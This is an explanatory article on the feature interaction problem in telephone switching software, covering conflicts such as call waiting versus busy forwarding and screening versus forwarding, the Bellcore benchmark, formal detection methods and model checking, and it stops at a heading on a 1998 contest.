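# The feature interaction problem in telecommunications and modular software

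## Telephone features and what it means for two of them to interact

In software engineering, a feature interaction occurs when two or more features that each work correctly alone do not all work correctly together. The name comes from telephony. Telephone engineers became increasingly aware of the problem from the end of the 1980s, as Bredereke recounts in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002), and from 1992 companies and universities met at a series of workshops on it. Researchers later found the same problem in families of programs built from shared code, in cars and homes, and in software assembled from AI components. The telephone is still the easiest place to start because most people know what an ordinary phone does.

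### Plain telephone service and what engineers add to it

In plain old telephone service (POTS), you lift the handset, hear a dial tone and dial a number. Either the other phone rings or you hear a busy tone. If someone answers, you talk and then hang up. POTS is the base system, the software that works without any added features.

A feature is a unit of functionality, such as call forwarding, added to a base system. Developers usually add features one at a time, and Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) note in *Feature interaction* that different people tend to build them and test each one in isolation. According to Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, features became possible in the 1960s, when computers took over the switches that connect calls. Features are often optional, so customers can subscribe to the ones they need. Zave writes a system with features as B + F1 +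 F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base and the plus sign stands for composition, which combines the features and the base so that they run as one system.

To say anything exact about such a system, one needs a specification, a description of what each part is supposed to do. It can be a paragraph of English or a formal diagram. In *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, Du Bousquet (1999) started from both kinds of description for twelve telephone features and turned the diagrams into state machines. A state machine lists the situations a thing can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Her machine for the calling side of an ordinary call starts in the state "idle". Lifting the handset produces a dial tone and moves the machine to "dialling". After the caller dials, if the line called is free, the machine moves to "alerting" and the caller hears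 ringing. If the line is busy, the caller hears the busy tone and can only hang up. When the other person answers, the machine reaches "talking". The called phone has a shorter machine, whose main states are idle, ringing and talking.

A property is a statement of what a feature must always or never do, precise enough that anyone can check a run of the system against it. For example, Calling Number Delivery shows a subscriber who is calling, and one of du Bousquet's properties for it is that the subscriber's phone displays a caller's number exactly when it starts ringing for that caller.

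In her model, composition acts like a selector. Plain service and the features all receive the same input. The phone receives the output of plain service until a feature becomes active, and then it receives that feature's output instead. Most problems start when two features are active at once, because someone must have chosen a rule for what the phone receives.

### Two features for one busy line

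Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, explains call waiting with an example involving three people. Nancy is talking to Greg when John calls her. Because Nancy has call waiting, John hears ringing instead of the busy tone he would get under plain service, and Nancy hears a short tone during her conversation. She presses the switch-hook briefly (a "flash") to put Greg on hold and talk to John. Each further flash switches her between Greg and John.

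Suppose instead that Nancy has call forwarding when busy. If John calls while her line is in use, the switch sends his call to a number she registered earlier, such as her office, without alerting her.

Now give her both features and let John call again.

1. The switch finds that Nancy is already in a call.
2. Under the specification of call waiting, the next step is ringing for John and a tone for Nancy.
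3. Under the specification of call forwarding when busy, the next step is to send John's call to the office.

The two features therefore specify different next steps for the same event in the same state. Either the call goes to the office and Nancy never gets the chance to take it, or she gets the tone and the call does not go to the office. As Calder and colleagues observe, the subscriber does not get what she expected in either case. Neither feature contains a mistake. They conflict because each specification covers what happens on a busy line as though no other feature did.

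Mobile networks choose between call waiting and call forwarding by distinguishing two ways a subscriber can be busy. Under *Call Waiting (CW)*, a mobile telephony standard from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the network may determine that the subscriber is busy, for instance because another call is already waiting (the standard normally allows one at a time). It then forwards the new call without offering it to her. Otherwise, it offers her the call and forwards it only if she signals that she is busy. 3GPP's *Call Forwarding on Mobile Subscriber Busy* uses the same two conditions. 3GPP classes this relation between the two services as "No impact" but adds a paragraph to clarify it.

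The rule works, but it changes what forwarding when busy does. If John calls while Nancy is talking to Greg, his call now goes to her office only after she rejects it. If she ignores the tone, the call counts as unanswered, and a separate feature, forwarding on no reply, handles it. This behaviour is a design choice, and it would not suit a subscriber who wanted undisturbed conversations.

In *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000) suggested that users should program what happens when the phone is busy, instead of selecting call waiting and call forwarding separately. This particular conflict cannot arise when a single instruction covers the situation, but subscribers have to write that instruction themselves.

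### A blocked number at the end of a forwarded call

Feature interactions are harder to handle when the features belong to different people. Suppose A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks calls from A's phone to any number on a list, and C's number is on the list. B has call forwarding when busy, which sends calls to C. A calls B, whose line is busy.

1. A dials B's number.
2. Screening looks up B's number in A's list, does not find it, and lets the call proceed.
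3. The switch finds B's line busy, and forwarding replaces B's number with C's.
4. C's phone rings, C answers, and A is now talking to someone on A's own blocked list.

Calder and colleagues, who give this example, say such cases are very hard to detect because the features may activate at different stages of the call and in different places in the network. B may well have set up the forwarding without knowing that A keeps a list.

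If the switch instead works out the final destination before screening it, A's screening works but B's forwarding does not. The lookup finds C's number on A's list and the call fails, even though B asked for calls to go to C.

Always letting a block override a forward does not suit every subscriber on an exchange, and neither does the reverse. Bredereke gives two examples, each with a single phone line. If the exchange applies screening before forwarding, a teenager can reach a number his parents have blocked by forwarding his line to it and then calling his own number. If forwarding comes first, a man who has blocked long-distance calls from his phone cannot forward his calls to a friend's house in a neighbouring town. Screening treats each forwarded call as a long-distance call from his line and blocks it, so he receives no calls.

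Bredereke argues that forwarding changes what "the called user" means. Under plain service, the number A dials always belongs to the phone that rings. Forwarding can make a different phone ring, and a screening list written for plain service doesn't specify whether it applies to the number dialled or the phone that rings. He proposes defining screening, and every other service that relies on the notion of a called user, on top of forwarding and in terms of the extended notion. This makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide what the parents' list and the traveller's list are for.

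Mobile standards resolve a similar conflict the way the parents would want. The May 2024 text of the call forwarding standard from ETSI, the European institute that publishes 3GPP's specifications, does not allow a subscriber to forward calls to a number that her own outgoing call bars block. For bars on international calls, 3GPP also requires the network to tell the subscriber about the conflict, so a traveller in that position would learn of it while setting up the forwarding rather than after a week of missing calls. This check compares two settings that belong to one subscriber. But in the case of A, B and C, the list belongs to A and the forwarding target to B, and A could add C to the list long after B registered the number.

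### The definition, and what it depends on

Du Bousquet works with a formal definition that she takes from a 1994 framework by Combes and Pickin. Write N for the network with plain service, F₁ to Fₙ for the features, P₁ to Pₙ for their properties, ⊕ for composition and ⊨ for "satisfies". There is an interaction when both of these lines are true:

N ⊕ Fᵢ ⊨ Pᵢ, for each i from 1 to n

N ⊕ F₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Fₙ ⊭ P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ

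Read aloud: if you add any one feature to plain service, the result satisfies that feature's property; if you add all the features together, the result does not satisfy all the properties together. (The sign ∧ means "and", so one broken property is enough.)

Suppose A calls B. A's screening feature should keep A's phone from ever reaching a number on A's list, and B's forwarding feature should make the call ring at C if B is busy. Each feature meets its requirement when it works alone. But if B is busy and C is on A's list, one requirement must fail, and the order in which the features are processed determines which.

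Whether two features interact under this definition depends on whether somebody has written the properties down and how they worded them. Suppose that P₁ had been "A's phone never completes a call when the number A dials is on the list". A dialled B, who is not on the list, so the property holds and by the definition there is no interaction, even though A and C are connected just as before.

Du Bousquet ran into this in both directions. Teen Line is a feature that restricts outgoing calls during homework hours. From its English description she inferred that no call should be charged to the subscriber in those hours, and so she found an interaction with call forwarding, which does charge the subscriber for the forwarded part of a call. The people who had set her the twelve features did not accept it, because in their view Teen Line had no such requirement. Meanwhile she missed real interactions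 with call waiting. For most features, hanging up ends the call; with call waiting it may be just one step in a call that continues. None of her properties covered when a call ends, since the descriptions had left it implicit. Her tool could run as long as she liked without reporting a violation of a property that nobody had stated. (She also tried model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model, and it needs the same properties.)

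The result also depends on the composition operator ⊕. Du Bousquet tried two rules for combining features that are active at the same time. One gives a chosen feature priority. The other merges the two outputs and flags an undefined message where they differ. Suppose A forwards calls to B and both subscribe to Calling Number Delivery. When someone calls A, the call rings at B, but the caller's number appears on A's display and not on B's. This violates two properties, because the number is missing where the phone rings and showing where it does not. If forwarding has priority, its blank output for A's display replaces the number there, so the second violation disappears even though the features and properties are the same. Zave doubts that anyone can give one general formal account of interaction, because what counts as an inconsistency depends on the language used to describe the features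 and on the composition operator.

The term "feature interaction" also appears in a largely unrelated literature in statistics and machine learning. There, features are the input variables of a model, and two of them interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Floor area and location, for example, interact in a model of house prices if an extra square metre adds more to the predicted price in the city than in the country. Input variables have no specified behaviour, so an interaction between them cannot violate a required property.

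### Interactions that people want

Under the formal definition, an interaction is not necessarily bad. Zave stresses that some interactions are helpful and that a good system has to make them possible. She writes that most of the literature instead assumes all interactions are bad.

Her main example is a set of features for handling a busy line, which might include forwarding the call, interrupting the person called, and offering voice mail. Each feature has an action, a condition under which it applies, and a priority. When a line is busy, the composition operator finds the features whose conditions hold and carries out the action of the one with the highest priority. Suppose forwarding has a higher priority than voice mail. If the conditions for both hold, the switch forwards the call and voice mail never starts, even though the description of voice mail, taken alone, requires it to start.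 This is an interaction by the formal definition, although the designers intended it.

The special operator lets developers add a feature without changing the old ones. Without it, whoever added forwarding would have to change voice mail's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2". With ten such features in strict order of priority, the lowest would need nine exceptions, and another for each new feature ranked above it. The interaction is a by-product of this modularity, and it would not occur under a different operator.

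Other good interactions break no property. In another of Zave's examples, a physician calls a patient from home, and an identification feature keeps his home number private by showing the patient the address he uses only for his practice. The patient calls back later, when the physician is out. Because the call goes to the practice address, it triggers the physician's Find Me feature, which locates him. This is not an interaction under the formal definition, because every property holds, but it is one under Zave's looser definition, which includes any way that one feature modifies or influences another.

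Sometimes the same behaviour is right for one person and wrong for another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call to Alice should go through to Carol's phone, because Bob is presumably sitting there. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should not go to Carol, who is Bob's secretary and has no business with Alice's calls. The switch has the same settings in both cases. Calling something an "unwanted interaction", the usual term for the bad kind, therefore involves a judgement about what people want, and the software may not contain the facts needed to make it.

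### How many combinations there are

Common telephone features often interact. Griffeth examined eight of them, including call waiting, three-way calling and 911 emergency calls. The specifications already described 37 interactions, which involved 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Engineers had noticed these interactions and written rules for them, so the counts do not measure how often things went wrong.

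Du Bousquet's twelve features form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. She tested 78 configurations with one or two features each, which fits 66 pairs plus 12 single features. A single feature can cause trouble by itself when two people subscribe to it. For example, two phones that forward calls to each other create a loop. The twelve features also form 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 sets of three, and if a subscriber can have any combination of features, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible selections.

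| Features | Pairs | Triples | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 256 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

People can write out a limited number of pairs by hand. ETSI's *Integrated Services Digital Network (ISDN); Supplementary service interactions* (2000), a guide to the services of one kind of digital telephone network, has at least 176 such entries, including one for call waiting and call forwarding when busy. But checking every pair can still miss an interaction that occurs only when three features are combined.

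The table also counts selections for only one phone, but A's screening and B's forwarding were on different phones. Two subscribers who each choose freely among twelve features have 4,096 × 4,096 joint selections, nearly 17 million. Each joint selection allows many possible calls, and an interaction may occur at any point in a call. Calder and colleagues concluded that manual inspection and simple testing were, in general, inadequate. According to Bredereke, public telephone switches already had hundreds of features in 2002.

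## The 1980s to the mid-1990s: telephone companies catalogue the interactions

Engineers had been adding features to computer-controlled switches since the 1960s, before the problems between features had a name. According to *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999), the phrase "feature interaction" seems to date from 1983, when Bellcore published a comprehensive set of feature descriptions. Bellcore was the research company of the regional telephone companies created by the break-up of AT&T.

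The break-up also divided the job of deciding how features should behave together. Griffeth, who worked at Bellcore, writes that Bellcore specified the required interactions among features older than the break-up, while manufacturers specified those among the features on their own switches. For newer features, Bellcore documented some existing or potential interactions.

### Checking each new feature against the old ones

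Early on, telephone companies compared each new feature with every existing one and decided what should happen when both applied. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, gives an example of such a rule for automatic callback, a feature in which the switch watches a busy line and sets up the caller's call once the line is free. A caller could not use callback if the busy person had call waiting, unless another call was already waiting, because only then would the caller get the busy signal that callback needs.

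The method works if engineers understand the new feature well and have time to go through the list. Adding one feature to a switch that has 300 requires 300 comparisons. Adding twenty at once requires 6,190, because the new features also have to be compared with each other. Griffeth and Lin (1993) wrote in *Extending telecommunications systems* that checking a particular pair can be easy, but the problem becomes hard when companies must add many features quickly.

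Adding features quickly was the purpose of the Intelligent Network, an international standard that moved the logic of new features out of the switch. The switch keeps a model of an ordinary call, the Basic Call Process. Bredereke (2004), in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*, describes how a feature attaches to it:

1. The call reaches a point in the model where a feature may step in, for example when the called line turns out to be busy.
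2. If the condition for the feature holds, the switch suspends the ordinary call and hands over control.
3. The feature runs its own logic, a chain of standard building blocks.
4. The ordinary call resumes, at more or less any point in the model.

Step 4 gives developers a lot of freedom. A forwarding feature, for instance, changes the ordinary call as well as adding to it. Every feature attaches directly to the Basic Call Process, and the standard does not let developers build one feature on top of another. They can therefore write a feature without knowing which others exist, which suits a market with many suppliers but leaves nobody responsible for how the features work together. The first version of the standard listed 38 features, which make 703 pairs. It also gave the switch a "feature interaction manager" but, as Bredereke notes, left implementers to decide how it should work.

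ETSI's *Intelligent Network (IN); Service and service feature interaction* (1995) acknowledged that different designers specified most of these services and that they ran on different networks. It also stated that engineers can resolve a conflict only within the group of networks where both services are visible. If a company's private exchange reroutes calls in a way that disrupts a service in the public network, and neither service extends to the other's network, engineers cannot resolve the conflict.

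McConnell, Nilson and Silverstein of Bell Atlantic wrote in *Feature interaction analysis in the Advanced Intelligent Network* (1993) that analysing interactions was a major obstacle to deploying services rapidly, and they set out requirements for software to automate the analysis. Bredereke judged in *Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification* (1996) that checking every feature by hand against every other was no longer feasible.

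By then the problem had a research community. In 1989 Bowen and colleagues had made what Areces and colleagues call one of the first attempts to define it in general, along with a software engineering framework for managing it. Griffeth and Lin chaired the first workshop on the problem, in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 1992, and edited issues of two engineering magazines in August 1993. In one of those issues, *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (Cameron and Velthuijsen, 1993) reviewed the existing approaches and found only partial solutions. It divided the approaches into avoidance (designing features so that unwanted interactions do not arise), detection and resolution, terms that later researchers kept.

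### The Bellcore benchmark

*A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) offered a common set of examples, so that people could see how much of the problem a method covered. Without a common set, researchers could always show that a new method worked on an example they had chosen themselves. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Bellcore. A longer version, with 22 numbered examples, followed in the proceedings of the 1994 workshop in Amsterdam.

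One of the benchmark's two classifications groups feature interactions by the number of users and network components involved, with a separate class for customer features that interact with the telephone company's own system features, such as billing. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) lists which examples belong in each class.

| Class | Examples | One of them |
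|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 5 | The same signal answers a waiting call and starts a three-way call |
| One user, several components | 3 | The # key means one thing to credit-card calling and another to voice mail |
| Several users, one component | 2 | A caller reaches a blocked number through forwarding |
| Several users, several components | 8 | Two phones forward their calls to each other |
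| Customer feature and system feature | 4 | A hotel's billing program guesses whether anyone answered |

Ten of the 22 examples involve several users, so a company that checked only the features on each customer's own line would miss them. The examples were chosen to cover a wide range, so these proportions don't measure how often each kind occurs in practice.

Cameron and colleagues also classified the examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Bredereke lists what falls under each of the three main causes.

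Some features break an assumption that another feature relies on. The assumption may concern what a number refers to, what data are available, who administers a part of the network, who controls the call, or which signals pass between parts of the network. Three-way calling, for example, works only if the subscriber can put the other person on hold, but in North America the 911 emergency service prevents anyone from putting its operator on hold. A subscriber who calls a distressed friend and then 911 can join the two calls, but one who calls 911 first can't put the operator on hold to call the friend.

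Other interactions come from limited network support. An ordinary phone has twelve buttons and a hook switch, so features have to share signals. With some calling cards, pressing # ended one call and started another without a new authorisation. Voice mail systems also used # during login, so someone using the card to check messages could cut off the call by trying to log in. Bell Canada solved this by requiring card users to hold # for two seconds. Network components may also exchange too little information. Some hotel billing programs had no access to the state of a call, so they treated it as answered after a fixed time. A guest could pay for a call that rang for a long time unanswered, or pay nothing for a short long-distance conversation.

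The remaining cause is intrinsic to distributed systems, where several computers act at once and share resources. Suppose A calls B, whose line is busy, and activates automatic callback. B has automatic recall, which returns the last call. When B hangs up, callback starts to connect A to B. If B activates recall at the same moment, each feature's call fails because the other person's line is busy. Both users can try again and get the same result.

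Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, argued that because the sources of interaction are so varied, no single approach could cope with the whole problem. Some causes are also more likely than others to persist when the technology changes. Zave, whose list of causes overlaps with the benchmark's, expected internet telephony to relieve only the shortage of signals.

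### How one feature disturbs another

An engineer can know the cause of an interaction without knowing what happens inside the call. Au and Atlee worked out what happens for much of the benchmark while testing an analysis tool, which detected 11 of the 23 interactions they counted. They modelled the caller's end and the called end as two state machines that exchange messages. At each end, features sit in a stack above plain service. A message from outside reaches the top feature first, which can pass it on, change it or keep it.

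Call waiting stops automatic callback by suppressing a busy message. If A called while B was talking to C, plain service would move the called end to a failure state, which would send A a busy message. B's call waiting blocks that move and makes the called end set up the call instead, so no busy message is sent. A's callback feature can start only after a busy message, so if B ignores the call-waiting tone, A gets neither a conversation nor a callback. Au and Atlee count two interactions: call waiting directly overrides plain service at B's end, and the missing message then disables callback at A's end. The trouble is hard to find from A's end because nothing there is faulty.

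Number delivery and number delivery blocking interact through data. The request from A's end to B's end contains A's number. Blocking changes the number before the request leaves, so B's delivery feature receives the altered version. All the messages arrive in the right order, so an engineer who compared only the sequence of events would see nothing wrong. Blocking is meant to cause this interaction. A wants privacy and B wants to know who is calling, and better equipment cannot satisfy both. For unlisted numbers, Bredereke's slides *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* suggest weakening one feature, for example by showing B a dummy number.

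Three-way calling and call waiting both need a bridge, the equipment that lets one line take part in a second call. The switch in the benchmark example has one bridge per line. If A is talking to B and uses call waiting to answer C, the bridge is in use, so an attempt to start a three-way call fails. Au and Atlee's tool finds such cases by counting the bridges in use. When all of them are in use, it treats another request as an interaction.

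The same two features also share the switch-hook flash. During a call it can mean "answer the waiting call" or "give me a dial tone for a third person". An extra button would remove this ambiguity but not the competition for the line's single bridge, and adding a second bridge would leave the flash ambiguous. A pair of features can therefore interact for more than one reason, so an engineer who fixes one interaction still has to check for others. The competition for the bridge also fits two categories in the classification by cause. Competition for resources comes under distributed systems, but a line with only one bridge could equally be a case of limited network support.

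The last case is a loop between two phones that forward their calls to each other. The call never reaches the state in which a phone rings, so the caller never gets through. Au and Atlee detect the loop by comparing the states that plain service can reach before and after they add the features. Adding forwarding at both ends makes many of the normal states unreachable.

A switch can prevent endless loops by limiting how many database queries a call may make. Bredereke's slides show how this limit can itself cause an interaction. A pizza chain advertises one number, and a feature called area number calling uses a query to find the branch for the caller's area. If the customer has originating call screening, that feature also needs a query to fetch the list of blocked numbers. If the switch allows only one query per call, screening uses it and the customer cannot order a pizza. Allowing two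 queries would fix this case, but the problem would return if a third feature also needed one.

### When the user loses track of the system

These analyses cover the network, but the user has to know what the phone will do next. Griffeth found that her telephone could ring for three reasons: somebody was calling, a call was still on hold after she hung up, or a line that the switch was monitoring had become free. The second happened often in her household. Someone would check voice mail and hang up so briefly that the switch registered a flash and put voice mail on hold. After the next call ended, the phone rang, and whoever answered heard the voice mail menu.

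In aviation, researchers had a name for this kind of surprise. A mode confusion occurs when a system's behaviour is out of step with the user's mental model of it. Bredereke, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, argued at the 2003 workshop that many unwanted telephone interactions are mode confusions as well. His definition has four parts, all restricted to the features that matter for the user at the time. REQ is what the telephone system really does, and REQᴹ is the user's model of it. SENSE turns real events into what the user perceives, and SENSEᴹ is the user's own idea of what she can perceive. There is a mode confusion exactly when

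SENSE(REQ) does not refine SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ).

"Refine" means that the phone, as she perceives it, does everything her model requires and nothing it rules out. After she dials, for instance, she expects to hear ringing or a busy tone, and does not expect her own phone to ring. If her model allows two outcomes and she doesn't know which will occur, neither one is a confusion.

Bredereke found 12 mode confusions in 8 of the benchmark's 22 examples. He attributed seven to incorrect knowledge of the system, four to users not considering a relevant feature, and one to imprecise observation.

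One case of wrong knowledge involves two people, A and B, who both have call waiting. A puts B on hold to talk to C. While on hold, B answers a call from D, which puts A on hold. A flashes to return to B but hears nothing, because B still has A on hold, which A had not realized could happen. If B now hangs up on D, B's copy of call waiting should ring B back, since A is still on hold there, but A's copy should treat B as having left the call. Engineers must choose one behavior, and B may well expect the other.

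It is easy to leave out a relevant feature. Suppose A is talking to B and flashes to start a three-way call. A call from C has just arrived, but A has not yet heard the tone. The switch treats the flash as an answer to C and connects A to C instead of giving A a dial tone. A rule that gives call waiting precedence settles what the switch should do, but A is still surprised. Bredereke suggests that call waiting should first sound its tone and then ignore flashes for about a second, until the user must have noticed. More generally, he recommends that features announce when they become active and, where possible, end with the call, so that people have fewer to remember.

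This approach catches problems that checking features against their own specifications can miss. ETSI's 1995 report uses the term "policy service interaction" for cases in which every service meets its basic technical requirements but the customer or the company still finds the result unacceptable. But Bredereke found confusions in only eight of the 22 examples, and he inferred them from the written descriptions, without observing telephone users. He suspected that the benchmark concentrated on technical problems, in which case it may contain too few errors of perception and memory. His list doesn't include the forwarding loop or number blocking. With number blocking, a clear announcement might tell B that the caller has withheld a number, but B still wouldn't know who was calling.

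## The 1990s to 2000: detecting interactions from specifications, and how well the tools scored

By the mid-1990s engineers had long lists of interactions, but people had to compile them by hand and could not keep up with the features. Researchers wanted a program that would take descriptions of two features and report whether the features interact. English is too imprecise for such a program, so most of this work used formal methods, which are notations with a precise mathematical meaning and tools for analysing descriptions written in them. Calder and colleagues counted roughly four publications on formal methods for every two on software engineering techniques and one on handling interactions during live calls. They sort the formal methods by whether an engineer has to describe the features' properties, their behaviour, or both.

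### Contradictions, generic faults and broken properties

An engineer who writes down only properties looks for a contradiction between them. The notation is often a temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Screening and forwarding might have these two properties:

- If C is on A's list, C's phone never rings for a call from A.
- Whenever A calls B and B is busy, C's phone eventually rings for that call.

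Suppose C is on the list and A calls B while B's line is busy. No sequence of events can satisfy both statements, and a program can detect this without a description of the switch. Felty and Namjoshi, who published a first version of their work in 2000, specified features in linear temporal logic, which treats each run of a system as a single sequence of moments.

Other researchers specified only the features' behaviour, usually as state machines. They composed the machines and searched the result for faults that are unwelcome in almost any system, such as deadlock, where every machine waits for another and none can proceed. They also looked for states that had become unreachable and for events with two possible next steps.

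Stepien and Logrippo (1995), in *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS*, looked for events with two possible next steps. LOTOS is a formal language for processes that run side by side and communicate. Suppose one feature goes through the events a, b, c and another goes through e, b, f. After a and e have happened, both features are waiting for b, and nothing in the description settles which of them will respond. In telephony, b could be the switch-hook flash, which call waiting and three-way calling both use. Their method has three steps:

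1. Collect the places where the same action appears in different features.
2. Check whether those features can run side by side.
3. Work backward from each occurrence to the start of a call, to see whether real events can lead to both at once.

For the flash in three-way calling, the path leads back through an established connection to a user lifting the handset and dialing. For the flash in call waiting, it leads back to another caller ringing that user during the conversation. Both paths fit into the same call, so the flash is ambiguous. Without checking that the paths fit together, the method would raise false alarms, because two features can contain the same action but never wait for it at the same moment. The search was only partly automatic, since its success depended on whether the person running it could pick promising paths and values.

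An ambiguous flash is a fault regardless of what the features are meant to do. When forwarding defeats screening, however, nothing gets stuck and no step is ambiguous, but the call reaches the wrong person. To find this kind of interaction in composed machines, an engineer also has to state what each feature should achieve and check the machines against those properties. The formal definition that du Bousquet used is based on this approach.

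Calder and colleagues point out that such a check can be only as complete as the list of properties, while a search for generic faults depends on how the researcher defines an interaction. They suggest the generic search may be better at finding interactions nobody predicted.

### Searching every state

Many of these methods rely on model checking. A model checker starts from the initial state of a model, tries every event that could happen there, and records the resulting states. It repeats this from each new state until no new ones appear, testing the property as it goes. If the property fails, the tool prints the sequence of events that led to the failure so that an engineer can replay it. If the search finishes without a failure, the property holds in every possible run of the model, which testing cannot establish because there may always be runs left to try.

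The difficulty is the number of states. If one phone can be in five states, four independent phones can be in 5⁴ = 625 combinations of states, and ten phones in nearly ten million. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

Au and Atlee measured how features add to the size of a model. They modelled a group of calls in which one user had three-way calling and another had call waiting. The composed model had 200 transitions (steps from one state to another) with three-way calling alone, 1,000 with call waiting alone, and more than 5,000 with both. It grew so much because the two features were nearly independent. One user could start a three-way call at any point while the other was switching between callers, and the tool had to consider each possible order of events. When both features belong to the same user, they restrict each other and the model is smaller. An exhaustive search can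 therefore take longest on the combinations least likely to cause trouble.

Au and Atlee suggested partial-order methods, which avoid exploring different orders of the same events when the order makes no difference. Even so, Calder and colleagues found only a few methods that could check a whole model against stated properties. Many others examined selected or incomplete behaviour, so they could find interactions but could not show that none remained.

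### Filtering out the harmless combinations

Another way to save effort is to discard combinations that seem unlikely to interact before analysing the rest in detail. EURESCOM P509, a project that European telephone companies ran from 1995 to 1997, made this filtering a separate stage. A company would update its descriptions of services, filter the combinations, analyse those that remained, and then look for solutions. The project left open which filtering technique a company should use.

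Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, proposed one that needs a single line per service. The line names the user whose subscription triggers the service, and gives the connection before and after the service acts. If (A, B) stands for a call from A to B, the lines for forwarding and screening are:

Forwarding, triggered by B: (A, B) → (A, C)

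Screening, triggered by A: (A, B) → (A, treatment)

A "treatment" is a tone or an announcement. The program rewrites one service's line with the users in every possible arrangement and compares each version with the other service's line, using six rules. One version of the screening line is (A, C) → (A, treatment). Forwarding produces the connection (A, C), which screening would send to an announcement, so one rule flags the combination. Another rule flags two services that the same user triggers from the same original connection, such as two kinds of forwarding on one phone line.

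Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on twelve well-known services, which form 66 pairs. Because users can take different roles, these pairs produced 1,026 call configurations. The filter flagged 95 of them, less than a tenth, and returned its results at once. Kolberg and Magill then studied the results more closely and found no interactions among the configurations it had discarded. This matters more than the time saved, because later stages cannot catch an interaction that the filter has discarded.

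The result covers twelve services that the filter's designers chose. The notation leaves out time and the contents of screening lists, so call waiting and automated callback have identical lines even though they act at different moments. It also covers only pairs of services and cannot describe a service with several connections, such as three-way calling. Whether some of the flagged configurations were problems was a matter of taste. For instance, if B forwards calls to C and C's voice mail answers, B may be annoyed that a machine took the call or content that the caller can leave a message.

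Filtering was popular nonetheless. According to Calder and colleagues, many researchers accepted that automatic tools could only guide a thorough human analysis.

### Features that cancel existing behaviour

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of statements still follows after you add more. Adding a feature to a telephone system is usually non-monotonic because the feature cancels something that was true before, which makes features awkward to describe in ordinary logic. For example, under plain service, anyone who calls a busy line hears a busy tone, but if the person called has call waiting, the caller may hear ringing instead.

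If an engineer simply adds a description of call waiting to the description of plain service, the two contradict each other, and a program that looks for contradictions will report an interaction. The report is correct but useless, since call waiting is meant to change what happens on a busy line.

The same difficulty can produce false alarms between two features. Suppose the description of number delivery includes the ordinary rule about busy tones for completeness. Call waiting contradicts this rule, so the program reports an interaction between the two features. But number delivery shows a caller's number when the phone rings, so the busy tone is irrelevant to it. An engineer could leave the rule out, but then the description would no longer specify what the feature leaves unchanged. Logicians call this the frame problem.

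Calder and colleagues credit Velthuijsen with first setting out the problem. He suggested non-monotonic logics, in which a new statement can withdraw an earlier conclusion, but most researchers kept to monotonic logics and added special techniques. Calder and colleagues single out Hall's foreground/background models, which separate the behaviour a feature is meant to provide (its foreground) from the behaviour it takes as given (its background). A new feature may then disturb the basic service without causing an alarm each time. For example, the busy tone is background for number delivery, and call waiting replaces it with foreground behaviour. Hall could recognize many such foreground-background clashes between features as spurious. Call waiting and forwarding when busy would still conflict, because each is meant to decide what happens to a call to a busy line.

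The separation requires some care. Automatic callback starts only after a busy message, and call waiting can suppress that message. An engineer who treated the message as background for callback might dismiss this interaction, even though it stops callback from working.

In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) stacked features as state machines on top of plain service, as in the model that Au and Atlee later tested. The connections between the machines let a feature cancel behaviour lower in the stack. Before a lower machine changes state, it sends notice through the machines above it. When plain service finds a line busy and is about to reject the call, call waiting can intercept the notice and start its own sequence instead. A feature can also force a lower machine into another state, but only by a transition that the lower machine already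 has.

### Au and Atlee's results on the benchmark

Au and Atlee used this model on the Bellcore benchmark. They could specify 15 of its 19 features, but only one of its six underlying services, plain telephone service. The restriction on transitions was one reason they could not specify the rest. For example, a calling-card customer can press # during a call to dial another number. This would move plain telephone service from an active call back to collecting digits, a transition it does not have. Au and Atlee had decided against letting features jump to arbitrary states, because this would violate the semantics of the state machines.

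Of the 23 interactions that they counted in the benchmark, their tool missed 12, for different reasons.

| Result | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Detected | 11 |
| Needed a check that was still under development | 4 |
| Involved features or services they could not specify | 7 |
| Depended on timing that the model left out | 1 |

The four in the second row include the case where A reaches a blocked number through B's forwarding. Screening relies on the assumption that it has checked everyone A is connected to, but forwarding adds someone it has not checked. The specifications recorded this assumption, but the program for testing such assumptions was not finished. Au and Atlee hoped it would raise the score to 15.

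No search, even on a faster computer, could have found the seven interactions in the third row, because they involve matters outside the notation's scope, such as billing, voice mail and calls from hotel rooms. Au and Atlee doubted that they could detect many of the remaining interactions even if they specified more of the services.

The last missed interaction is the race between automatic callback and automatic recall, in which two people keep calling each other and finding the line busy. Au and Atlee had left out durations to make the analysis more efficient, so the model lacked the information needed to reveal the race. The omission also added unrealistic runs. For example, after the called person hangs up, a real switch waits only a limited time before it ends the call, but in the model other features could go through any number of steps before that time ran out.

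### The 1998 contest

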